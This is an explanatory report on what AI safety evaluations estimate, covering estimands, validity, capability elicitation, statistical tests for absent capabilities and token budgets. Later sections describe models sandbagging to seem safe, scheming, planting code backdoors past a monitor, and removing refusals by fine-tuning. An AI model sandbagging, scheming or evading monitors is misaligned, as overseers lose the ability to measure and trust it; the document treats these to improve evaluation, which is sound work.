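# What AI safety evaluations estimate: causal questions behind tests of dangerous capability and propensity

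## What is an estimand, and why does an evaluation need one?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to do something harmful. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, mostly on large language models. They give the model tasks or staged situations, record what it does, and report a number, such as the share of hacking tasks it solved or the share of runs in which it sabotaged its user's work. Companies use these numbers to decide what to release and under which safeguards. To use them well, they need to know which quantity each number estimates. Statisticians call that quantity the *estimand*.

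In a hypothetical evaluation, a team gives a model 60 hacking tasks. In each one, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a secret string. The model works inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model. It gets one attempt per task and solves 12, so the team reports a success rate of 20%.

An engineer checking whether last week's software update broke anything needs the model's score on these 60 tasks in this setup, which is 20%. A security official wants the best score a skilled attacker could get from the model after rewriting the prompts, adding tools, retraining it on hacking examples and paying for a hundred attempts per task. The 20% is at best a lower bound on that score. Someone worried about amateurs wants to know how much more a novice achieves with the model than without it, which the test didn't measure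 because it included no novices. A company about to deploy the model on its own network wants to know how often it would attack a system without being asked. The test can't show this, because every task told the model to attack.

Evaluators call the skilled attacker's best score the model's capability, the novice's gain its uplift, and the rate of unrequested attacks its propensity. None of these determines the others. A model with strong refusal training might score 5% in an ordinary test and 50% once someone trains the refusals away. A model that can break into nearly any system might never do so unless instructed.

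### Estimand, estimator, estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate, stated before anyone collects data. An estimator is the procedure used to calculate a number, called the estimate, from the test results. In the hacking example, the estimator is the number of tasks solved divided by the number set, and the estimate is 20%. The four readers of the report see the same estimator and estimate, but the estimand is different for each of them, so nobody can recover it from the number or the code that computed it.

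*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on evaluating interactive language-model systems, has a neat case of one estimator with several targets. The procedure averages some metric over all units and turns for a new model, does the same for the old one, and subtracts:

τ̂ = μ̂(M₁) − μ̂(M₀)

The unit is a prompt in a benchmark, a simulated conversation in a user simulation, and a real person in an A/B test, which is a live experiment that assigns different users to different models. All three subtract one model's result from another's, but they estimate different quantities. If users start asking harder questions because the new model is better, the A/B result will change, but the benchmark result cannot, because its prompts are fixed.

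### How drug trials came to name their target

The practice of formally stating an estimand comes from medicine. Its main text is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), which statisticians call E9(R1). It was published by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules. American companies use the Food and Drug Administration's edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). In *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) trace the impetus to a 2010 report by the US National Research Council on missing data in trials. They also describe a concern from the same period that analysts often kept only the patients who had followed the protocol exactly, which left groups that were no longer comparable.

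A diabetes trial that Drury and colleagues discuss illustrates the problem. PIONEER 1 compared the drug semaglutide with a placebo, and the outcome was the change in HbA1c, a blood marker of sugar levels. Patients whose sugar stayed too high could take rescue medication, and more of the placebo patients needed it. The difference at the end of the trial therefore compares semaglutide plus any rescue drugs with placebo plus any rescue drugs. This is a sensible measure of what happens when a doctor prescribes semaglutide, but not of what semaglutide alone does over a year, since the rescue drugs presumably narrowed the gap. The same trial leaves room for two estimands, and before the guideline a trial report could easily leave unclear which one it estimated.

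Under E9(R1), a trial team has to specify the treatments it compares, the population, the outcome variable, the summary statistic, and how it will handle intercurrent events. These are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as stopping the drug, taking another one, or dying. The team can use the outcome regardless of the event, build the event into the outcome (for example, by counting a patient who quits because of side effects as a failure), or ask what would have happened without it. It can also look only at the time before the event, or restrict the question to patients who would never have had it.

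Model evaluations have intercurrent events too. Suppose a model solved 12 of 60 hacking tasks and refused 15 of the 48 it failed. If refusals count as failures, it scores 20%. What it would have scored had it not refused can't be estimated from the existing runs; someone has to suppress the refusals and test again. Dropping the refused tasks gives 12 out of 45, or 27%, which describes the model's performance on the tasks it attempted. But comparing two models this way is misleading, because their scores come from different tasks. The FDA warns against a similar comparison in drug trials, because the patients who stop taking the new drug often differ from those who stop taking the control.

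The guideline also distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. If the practice computer crashed during three tasks, the results the team wanted from those tasks are missing data. A refusal is an intercurrent event, so the team has a result but must decide how to count it.

The order of work matters as much as the list. The team starts with the clinical question, derives the estimand from it, and only then picks a method. Even in medicine, practice has not fully settled. Six years after the guideline's adoption, *Topics requiring clarification* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) still listed points for ICH to clarify.

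### The same discipline for machine learning

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, applied the framework to AI. They argue that evaluators too often compute a benchmark score without saying what it should generalise to. In their version, an estimand has four parts. The *metric* is what the evaluator measures on each item, and the *scope* is the population of items or situations the result is about. *Data acquisition* covers how the evaluator obtains the data and handles problems such as missing or inconsistent labels. *Aggregation* is the rule that combines the measurements into one summary.

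Their first example doesn't involve language models, which makes the problem easier to see. Binette and Reiter predict median house values in the 20,640 census block groups of California. They draw 2,000 block groups at random, train a linear regression and a small decision tree on them, and choose between the two by standard leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one data point at a time, trains on the rest and checks the prediction. Over the whole state the tree is far better, with a typical error of about $74,000 against about $200,000 for the linear model. The cross-validation estimates of mean squared error are also nearly unbiased. Averaged over many repetitions, they are 4.00 for the linear model and 0.553 for the tree, against true averages of 4.02 and 0.553. But over 50,000 repetitions the procedure picked the worse model 75.3% of the time.

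A few unusual districts explain this. Some block groups have extreme values, for instance in average occupancy, and the linear model predicts house prices in the negative millions for them. Squared error and the mean both give these predictions enormous weight, so they dominate the true error, yet most samples of 2,000 contain none of these districts. The error estimates are right on average only because a minority of samples produce huge ones. An evaluator gets only one sample, which will usually underestimate the error.

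An evaluator who goes through the four parts in order finds the mismatch and some ways to fix it. They could sample districts by type, or estimate error separately for cities and countryside. Checking for negative house prices would also have exposed the problem. Safety evaluations are worryingly similar, because the harm people worry about may also occur in rare situations that a modest random sample leaves out.

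Data acquisition is the part people most easily forget. Binette and Reiter describe an earlier project of Binette's in which annotators had to decide which patents belonged to the same inventor. To save time, they started from the system's own guesses and corrected them. The resulting score measured how far the system's output was from a copy of that output with only the fairly obvious errors corrected. Binette and Reiter advise declaring that distance as the estimand, instead of claiming to have measured accuracy and mentioning the bias in a footnote. This seems right, and it applies directly to evaluations that another AI model grades.

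### Potential outcomes

The clinical guideline contains very little mathematics. To be precise about "what would have happened", statisticians use *potential outcomes*. Each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another with the control, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, but a randomised trial can estimate the average effect by comparing the average outcomes of the two groups.

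In an AI evaluation, Y(c) is the result that would follow if the model ran in configuration c. The configuration is everything fixed around the model, including the prompt, question format, scaffold, tools, budget and context. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller inventory, which includes the model's exact version, the access route (a raw programming interface or a consumer assistant) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for prompt templates, retrieval policies and the routers that assign queries to models. Yᵢ(c) is the result on task i, equal to 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not.

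The engineer's 20% is then the average of Yᵢ(c₀) over 60 particular tasks, where c₀ is the configuration the team ran. This target is descriptive because the team has observed everything in it except random variation between runs.

A contrast between configurations is plainly causal. The effect of replacing scaffold c₀ with scaffold c₁ is

E[Y(c₁) − Y(c₀)],

where E stands for the average over the tasks of interest and over the randomness of the model's output. Evaluators have an advantage over doctors here, because they can run a fresh copy of the same model on the same task both ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses this design, with the same items and the same models with and without a scaffold, to measure the causal effect of particular scaffolds.

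The company with the network wants a different quantity, the average of Y(d), where d is a deployment that has not happened yet. This is an average outcome under an intervention that nobody has made yet, though it can be mistaken for a description because it involves no subtraction. Results from c₀ can help estimate it only under some assumption about how Y(c₀) and Y(d) are related.

All of this requires c to be definite. *Compared to What?* (2026) shows how easily this requirement fails with language. Suppose a researcher changes a patient's gender in a medical prompt and the model's advice changes. The edit is exact, but the "effect of gender" is still indefinite, because the new words also alter vocabulary, grammar and word statistics, and a different way of writing the same change could have a different effect. An evaluator can report the effect of the exact edit, or the average effect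 over many ways of writing the change, but should not present one as the other.

Averaging of this sort also gives a cleaner target for ordinary scores. *Measured or Real?* (2026) treats each pairing of an instruction wording with an order of answer options as one *replicate*, and models the measurement of item i under replicate s as

θ̂ᵢₛ = θᵢ* + eᵢₛ.

The target value θᵢ* is the item's average over the whole population of replicates, and e is the noise from using one particular replicate. An evaluator can choose as the estimand either the score under one fixed prompt or the average score over many prompts. If the fixed prompt happens to use a wording the model does unusually well with, the model's score on it will be higher than its average over many prompts.

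### Confounding and effect modification

*Confounding* occurs when a comparison misleads because a common cause affects both the factor compared and the outcome. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model solves 60% of hard queries and 95% of easy ones, while the small model does worse on both, at 40% and 90%. If the router gives the large model 80 hard queries and 20 easy ones, and the small model 20 hard and 80 easy, then in the logs the large model solves 67% of its queries and the small one 80%. The small model looks better because difficulty affected both which model got a query and how likely it was to be solved. If each model had answered all 200 queries, the large one would have solved 77.5% and the small one 65%.

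*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial example. Newer families of models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures may explain part of this, but over the same years developers have also tuned their training data towards the benchmarks' tasks. Calendar time affects both the architecture and the data, so a plain comparison of older and newer families includes some of the data's effect in the estimated effect of the architecture.

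*Effect modification* means that the same change has different effects on different models or tasks. Binette and Reiter report success rates for two small language models on a benchmark of formatting instructions. On easy questions, Llama 2 7b got 88% and Mistral 7b got 80%. On hard questions, Llama got 36% and Mistral got 45%. Replacing Llama with Mistral therefore lowers the success rate by 8 points on easy questions and raises it by 9 on hard ones. Both comparisons are fair and need no correction, but there is no single answer to which model follows formatting instructions better. Llama comes out ahead if fewer than about 47% of the questions are hard, and Mistral does if more are, so whoever builds the benchmark determines the ranking by choosing the mix.

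People often confuse confounding with problems of generalisation when they discuss format and scaffolding. A scaffold confounds a comparison only when it differs between the things compared. If one company reports its model's hacking score with an elaborate scaffold and another reports a bare model's score, the difference between the scores reflects both the models and the scaffold. If a single team runs both models in the same scaffold, even a poor one, that confounding is gone, but the result may not generalise. The ranking holds for this scaffold and may flip under another that suits one model better. Using the same setup for both models removes the confounding, while only testing in several setups, or in the one that matters, helps with generalisation.

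### Four ways for a conclusion to fail

Social scientists have an established scheme for sorting such problems. Shadish, Cook and Campbell set it out in their textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, and König and colleagues have adapted it to research on large AI models. Their own subject is training. They ask what a change a to a training recipe ψ does to an outcome y, and define the effect as

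τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

with ∅ for the unmodified recipe. They leave the validity of the benchmarks themselves to one side, but the scheme carries over to evaluations once the configuration takes the place of the recipe.

*Statistical validity* means that an estimate from a finite, noisy sample is close to the value it would take with unlimited data. This also depends on the estimand. If the 60 hacking tasks are a random sample from a large pool, 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 32% across the pool (95% confidence interval). If those 60 tasks are the whole target, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported interval unless they know which pool of tasks it covers.

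*Internal validity* is the degree to which a difference in results reflects the cause claimed for it. Confounding is the standard threat, and selection is another. For example, König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately test many variants of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best score, which makes their training choices look more effective than they are.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. Developers often try out a training choice on small models because large ones cost too much, but König and colleagues point out that small experiments, however many, cannot show that the finding holds for large models. That requires a test at the larger scale. Likewise, repeating an evaluation in one scaffold does not show what the result would be in another.

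*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a model memorises in its initial training, researchers often fine-tune an already trained model on such text for several passes and then try to extract it. But repeated passes make a model memorise more, and models tend to forget text they saw only once, early in training. Even a flawless experiment that finds a real effect will therefore overestimate the leakage the researchers set out to measure.

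### Does the score measure the thing?

Construct validity is the oldest of these worries and probably the hardest. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) was written for psychologists who had no external measure of traits such as anxiety. Researchers can check the predictions of a test that only has to predict something observable, or the sampling of a test whose items come from a defined universe of tasks. When neither check is enough, they use construct validation to answer the question "What constructs account for variance in test performance?"

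They illustrate it with a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together these results can settle the question, though no single correlation does, because the first two fit anxiety and the near-zero correlations count against ambition.

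A hacking score can be checked the same way. If it reflects hacking skill, it should agree with other hacking tests that different people built. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) draws the same conclusion about benchmarks in general, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks patterns of agreement and disagreement across 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks. A difficulty peculiar to AI is that newer models tend to be better at most things at once, so two capability tests can correlate across models for that reason alone. Low correlations where the theory predicts them are therefore stronger evidence that a test measures the intended skill than high correlations are.

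*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two common kinds of failure, using terms from the psychologist Samuel Messick. *Construct under-representation* means that the test leaves out part of the attribute, as a hacking suite would if it contained only web applications. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores depend on something other than the attribute, such as a habit of refusing or a memory of published solutions. Checking for either failure requires a definition of the attribute, which many benchmarks lack or leave in dispute. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the concept or none, and a little under half gave no argument or evidence for construct validity.

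In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) criticised the focus on patterns of evidence and proposed a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests made for humans, applies both conditions to models, and the existence condition may well be the harder one to meet. A language model may have no single hacking ability, only a set of skills that vary separately. In that case, the 20% would still be a good average over tasks, but it would not measure a trait.

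Borsboom's condition is a causal claim about how the attribute affects the score, whereas a contrast such as Y(c₁) − Y(c₀) is about how the configuration affects it. An experiment can establish the effect of a scaffold without showing whether skill, refusals or memorised solutions produced the scores.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, questions whether a causal link between attribute and scores can make an instrument valid regardless of its use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) instead locates validity in the argument from score to conclusion, and breaks that argument into three steps: from the score on a benchmark to the expected score on similar items, from there to other relevant benchmarks, and from those to the task in the abstract. Each step needs its own conditions and evidence. This approach is more usable for most evaluation reports, because a team can claim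 the first two steps without claiming the third. Borsboom's condition is also weak if taken literally, because a test meets it when the attribute has some influence on the scores, even if refusals have more. Still, for any test meant to measure a disposition, it is worth asking whether the disposition influences the scores.

Many tests of whether a model would behave safely describe a scenario and grade the model's written reply. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes that such replies measure how models behave in real deployments. In Borsboom's terms, the scores may vary with what a model has learned to write about attacking a network and hardly at all with what it does when it has a terminal and a reason to attack. To find out, evaluators would have to give the same models real tools in a contained setting and check whether those with better answers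 also attack less often.

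## What does a dangerous capability evaluation estimate?

The security official in the hacking example wanted the best score a skilled attacker could get from the model. Developers and government institutes run dangerous capability evaluations to estimate quantities of this kind. They want to find out whether a model could break into a company's network, say, or help someone make a pathogen, if people tried hard to get it to. The estimand is therefore a maximum. Let C be the set of configurations in which someone could run the model, and P the population of tasks. The model's capability is then

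K(C, P) = max over c in C of E[Yᵢ(c)],

where E now averages over tasks i from P. In other words, K is the expected success rate in the best configuration available. C can include fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself and not just its surroundings, but attackers who can do it will, so each way of fine-tuning counts here as one more configuration.

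### Whose methods count?

K is undefined until we specify which configurations C contains. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 20% of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 35% with better prompts and tools, and 55% after fine-tuning on recorded break-ins. If C contains only the plain prompts a lone novice would use, K is 20%. K is 35% for a funded group that can build its own tools, and 55% for the developer or a thief with a copy of the model's weights. Adding configurations to C cannot lower K, so the developer's figure is also an upper bound for the group and the novice. K is the model's own success rate, but what a novice achieves with the model's help also depends on the novice, so measuring that requires a trial with people.

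C also needs an upper limit. If it includes a prompt that contains the solutions, every model counts as having every capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary. Because this C contains only prompts, it suits a model that outsiders can reach only by sending it text, but it is too small for one whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

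The choice of C therefore depends on the threat. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests how well models work autonomously, states in its elicitation guidelines that fine-tuning matters if the developer might publish the model, someone might steal it, or the developer's own staff could modify it. Even when none of these applies, users of a widely deployed model will try a great many prompts, and the evaluator has to allow for what they might find.

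An agent's score also depends on how much money is spent running it. In a post on ability metrics, METR (2026) writes the score as a function s(x) of the amount spent, x. If the curve levels off early, the score at one reasonable budget gives a reader nearly as much information as the whole curve. Evaluators often report the score at the plateau, but if the curve never levels off, there is no plateau score, and K is defined only for a stated budget.

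### From a proxy task to a risk

Nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a bioweapon, so evaluators use safer or easier tasks instead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous capability evaluation as a measure of performance on proxy tasks, which should give strong evidence of how close the model is to a threshold for severe harm. One proxy is a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

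In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer divides an evaluation into four steps. Suppose a company worries that a model will plant backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, in its code. The company first specifies a *risk metric*, the number of backdoors planted over the deployment. It then constructs a *proxy task*, a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor while a monitor watches. For the *elicitation*, a red team playing the attacker prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks the team can devise. Finally, the company *extrapolates* from the proxy results to the number of backdoors in the real deployment.

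K describes only the proxy task and the elicitation, so getting from K to the risk metric takes a further argument, whose strength depends on the proxy. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual tests are informative in only one direction, since a model that fails is probably safe while a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. This is because the proxies are easier than the real task. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, because a success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure may only reflect a poor prompt. An evaluation with an easy proxy and weak elicitation can therefore settle very little, whether the model passes or fails.

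Clymer also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that share the same techniques. *Human-bounding elicitation* is meant to bound what people could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Its success depends on how the evaluators' labour and skill compare with those of the people they represent. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists it represents, but it can't represent the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years. Once a model's weights are public, that community's future methods belong in C. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety because later advances in scaffolding could make a model dangerous even if it was harmless when the developer tested it.

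*Generalization-bounding elicitation* is meant to bound what a model might do if something in deployment unlocks behaviour that never appeared in testing. This can happen without a human adversary. The model may perform badly in the evaluation, perhaps on purpose, and perform well later. C then consists of the situations the deployment will produce. Nobody can list these in advance, and the size of the red team doesn't help us judge whether the evaluation covered them.

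In a safety argument, a capability result supports a conditional claim. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses such results to bound the probability of an unacceptable outcome given that the model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. How likely the model is to scheme is a question about propensity.

### "The model can" and "the model cannot"

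To show that a model can do something at some rate p₀, an evaluator needs only one configuration in C with an expected success rate of at least p₀. The evaluator should still check that the model didn't memorise a published solution or cheat the scoring. To show that the model cannot do it at that rate, the evaluator has to establish that the rate is below p₀ in every configuration in C, including those they haven't tried.

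For this reason, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models capability testing as estimating a lower bound on what AI systems can do, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds among the basic limits of evaluations. Clymer, on the other hand, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound, but this bound requires more than test results, which alone only bound K from below. It also requires an argument that the elicitation was at least as strong as anything the model will meet in deployment, and the bound is only as good as that argument.

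Even within a single configuration, showing that a capability is absent takes many trials. Suppose a model fails all 60 tasks in a random sample of hacking tasks. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 60 independent failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound is therefore 4.9%, so a model that succeeds once in 25 attempts could still have produced this result. Ruling out a 1% success rate at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 5%. Running each of the 60 tasks five times isn't enough, because the 300 runs still cover only 60 tasks from the pool.

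Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold therefore has to reflect how many attempts the attacker can make.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim of absence as the result of a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the success rate is at least p₀ and concludes that it is lower only if so few successes would be improbable under that assumption. The paper derives exact tests for finite samples and calculates their power, the probability of concluding absence when the capability is absent.

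Requiring 299 clean trials gives the test limited statistical power. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, will still succeed at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator then cannot rule out a rate of 1%. A plan with 628 trials that allows up to two successes keeps the same 5% risk of a false all-clear and correctly rules out a 1% rate for this model about 97% of the time.

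Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it is decisive. Suppose the test compares a success rate of 1% with one of 0.1%, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each failure is weak evidence for the lower rate, each success is strong evidence for the higher one, and the test ends after 326 trials if all of them are failures. They report that when the capability is truly absent, sequential testing gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error among the tests, ruling out a 1% rate for each of five capabilities takes 459 trials per capability without a success.

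When they applied these tools to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. These evaluations were too small to establish whether the models had the capabilities.

All these bounds apply only to the configuration the team ran, so a larger sample wouldn't have settled the matter either. A model that refuses every hacking request will produce 299 failures as reliably as a model that cannot hack. When every result is zero, more trials of the same kind may also be a poor use of money. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating success on those, which at least shows how far the model gets.

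### Searching too little, and picking the winner

A team that tries one prompt and one scaffold will usually underestimate K, since the best configuration is probably one it never ran. A team that tries many configurations and reports the highest score can make the opposite mistake. Suppose it tests ten settings on the same 50 tasks, and each setting has a true success rate of exactly 20%. By luck, some will score above 20% and some below. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will average about 29%, although K for these settings is 20%. In symbols, with Ŷ(c) for the observed score in configuration c,

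E[max over c of Ŷ(c)] ≥ max over c of E[Y(c)].

The excess is smaller if the model tends to solve the same tasks under each setting, because the scores then rise and fall together. It is larger with more settings or fewer tasks.

A separate development set solves this problem. The team tries its ten settings on one set of tasks, picks the one that scores highest, and runs only that setting on tasks it didn't use to choose. In the example, the test score will average 20%. It is still a lower bound on K for a larger C, since the team may have picked a setting that did well on the development set by luck, or never tried the best one.

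Taking the best of many attempts at a single task, by contrast, is often legitimate. A hacker can try each task ten times and keep any success, because they know when they have found the secret string. METR describes this best-of-n approach as one possible elicitation strategy. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts per task solve 89% of tasks. But someone who asks for a laboratory protocol ten times may not know which answer is correct. Best-of-n belongs in C only if the person using the model can recognise a success.

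METR's guidelines turn the development set into a full procedure. Evaluators work on the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they have dealt with the main causes of failure on the development tasks, and then move to the test set. What they may still repair there depends on the kind of failure:

- *Spurious failures* include refusals, crashes and truncated instructions. Evaluators should fix these even on the test set, either by repairing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.
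- *Real failures*, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development set but let them stand on the test set.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step carefully may run out of budget, for example, but hurrying it could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can either patch these like spurious failures or fix them on the development set and accept what remains.

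A refusal is an intercurrent event, and under METR's rule the evaluator estimates what would have happened without it. Counting a refused run as a success further assumes that the model would have succeeded, when it might have tried and failed. METR tolerates such overestimates and warns evaluators against using their discretion over reruns to lower a score. This seems right for a test of danger, although it makes the result unsuitable for ranking models. If the development score is far above the test score, the team may have tuned its setup to particular tasks. METR called these rules informed guesses, and in 2024 it had not carried out a full evaluation with them.

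METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organization's current practice. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Afterwards, they look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

### How much the computing budget changes the score

A configuration's token budget caps the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model can read and write. Evaluators have measured its effect on capability scores more thoroughly than that of any other part of the configuration. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budget on their private hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose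 from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

The runs were also cheap, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60 at the 50-million-token limit. A lone attacker could afford them, so C should probably include budgets of this size even when it describes a weak adversary. The evaluator has to spend more, because an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

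A token cap also distorts results systematically. It cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer take models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, estimates the effect on the *time horizon*, the task length, in skilled human working time, at which a model has a given chance of success. At 80% reliability on hacking tasks, the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects how fast capability appears to improve. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

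*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. The researchers ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold, and measured how much performance improved when the inference budget rose from the top of the usual range to a much higher cap.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
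|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The size of the gain depends a good deal on the starting token budget. AISI puts the gain on the two software benchmarks at about 25% because it measures from 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues measure from the much larger budgets that some published evaluations already allow.

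Other results also show little or no gain from a larger budget. When METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens on its own suite of mostly software tasks, the model's time horizon barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), however, found that success on Cybench did rise with spending, while on a benchmark of defensive security work the models that spent more did not necessarily do better.

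These findings are compatible because the effect of a larger budget depends on the model and the task, which is called effect modification. AISI found that older models gained less from large budgets than newer ones did. The gains also seem largest on tasks where a model can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit.

McFadyen and colleagues varied this by telling models in half the runs whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. They also counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right, even when the model could not tell which one. Scoring only the first or the last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The higher figures therefore apply to a user who can recognise a correct answer.

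Success also depends on how an attacker divides the budget, and the best division varies by model and task. Splitting the same total among ten separate attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one long attempt.

If a curve is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues include ten models on AISI's hacking tasks, and all were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, found no plateau on two simulated networks. McFadyen and colleagues, who include two newer models, found that the oldest and newest of five models leveled off on the larger network. The oldest apparently couldn't get any further,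 while the newest had already completed most of the steps. Either curve might rise again with a better scaffold.

Evaluators usually estimate the low-budget end of these curves from long runs, for example by checking what the model had achieved after the first million tokens. METR points out that an agent that knows it has a small budget may plan differently, so a separate run with that budget could give a different result. The separate run is the relevant one for a poorly funded attacker.

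### When the model underperforms

More tokens won't help if the model isn't using its full abilities. It may refuse, imitate a mediocre human when it could do better, or *sandbag*, which means deliberately doing worse than it could, for instance to seem safe. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with any request. Clymer expects this training to remove most aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion shows up throughout it. The training may not remove sandbagging limited to the few tasks that matter most, but for those a developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability itself.

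The argument for such fine-tuning is that a model that underperforms on the test tasks will probably also underperform on similar training tasks. Poor performance there raises the loss (the error that training reduces) or lowers the reward, so training discourages it. Dropping a rule like "do badly when tested" is a simple change that should need few examples, just as a handful is enough to remove refusals. The improvement should then carry over to the test tasks.

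Each step can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, and the model sandbags on only one, which concerns colluding with other models. That task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, in which case the model is never trained on it. Training also penalizes underperformance only if the training signal can detect it. A model trained on human demonstrations learns to match the humans even if it could do better. The model's best strategy may also differ from a human's. For example, agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did.

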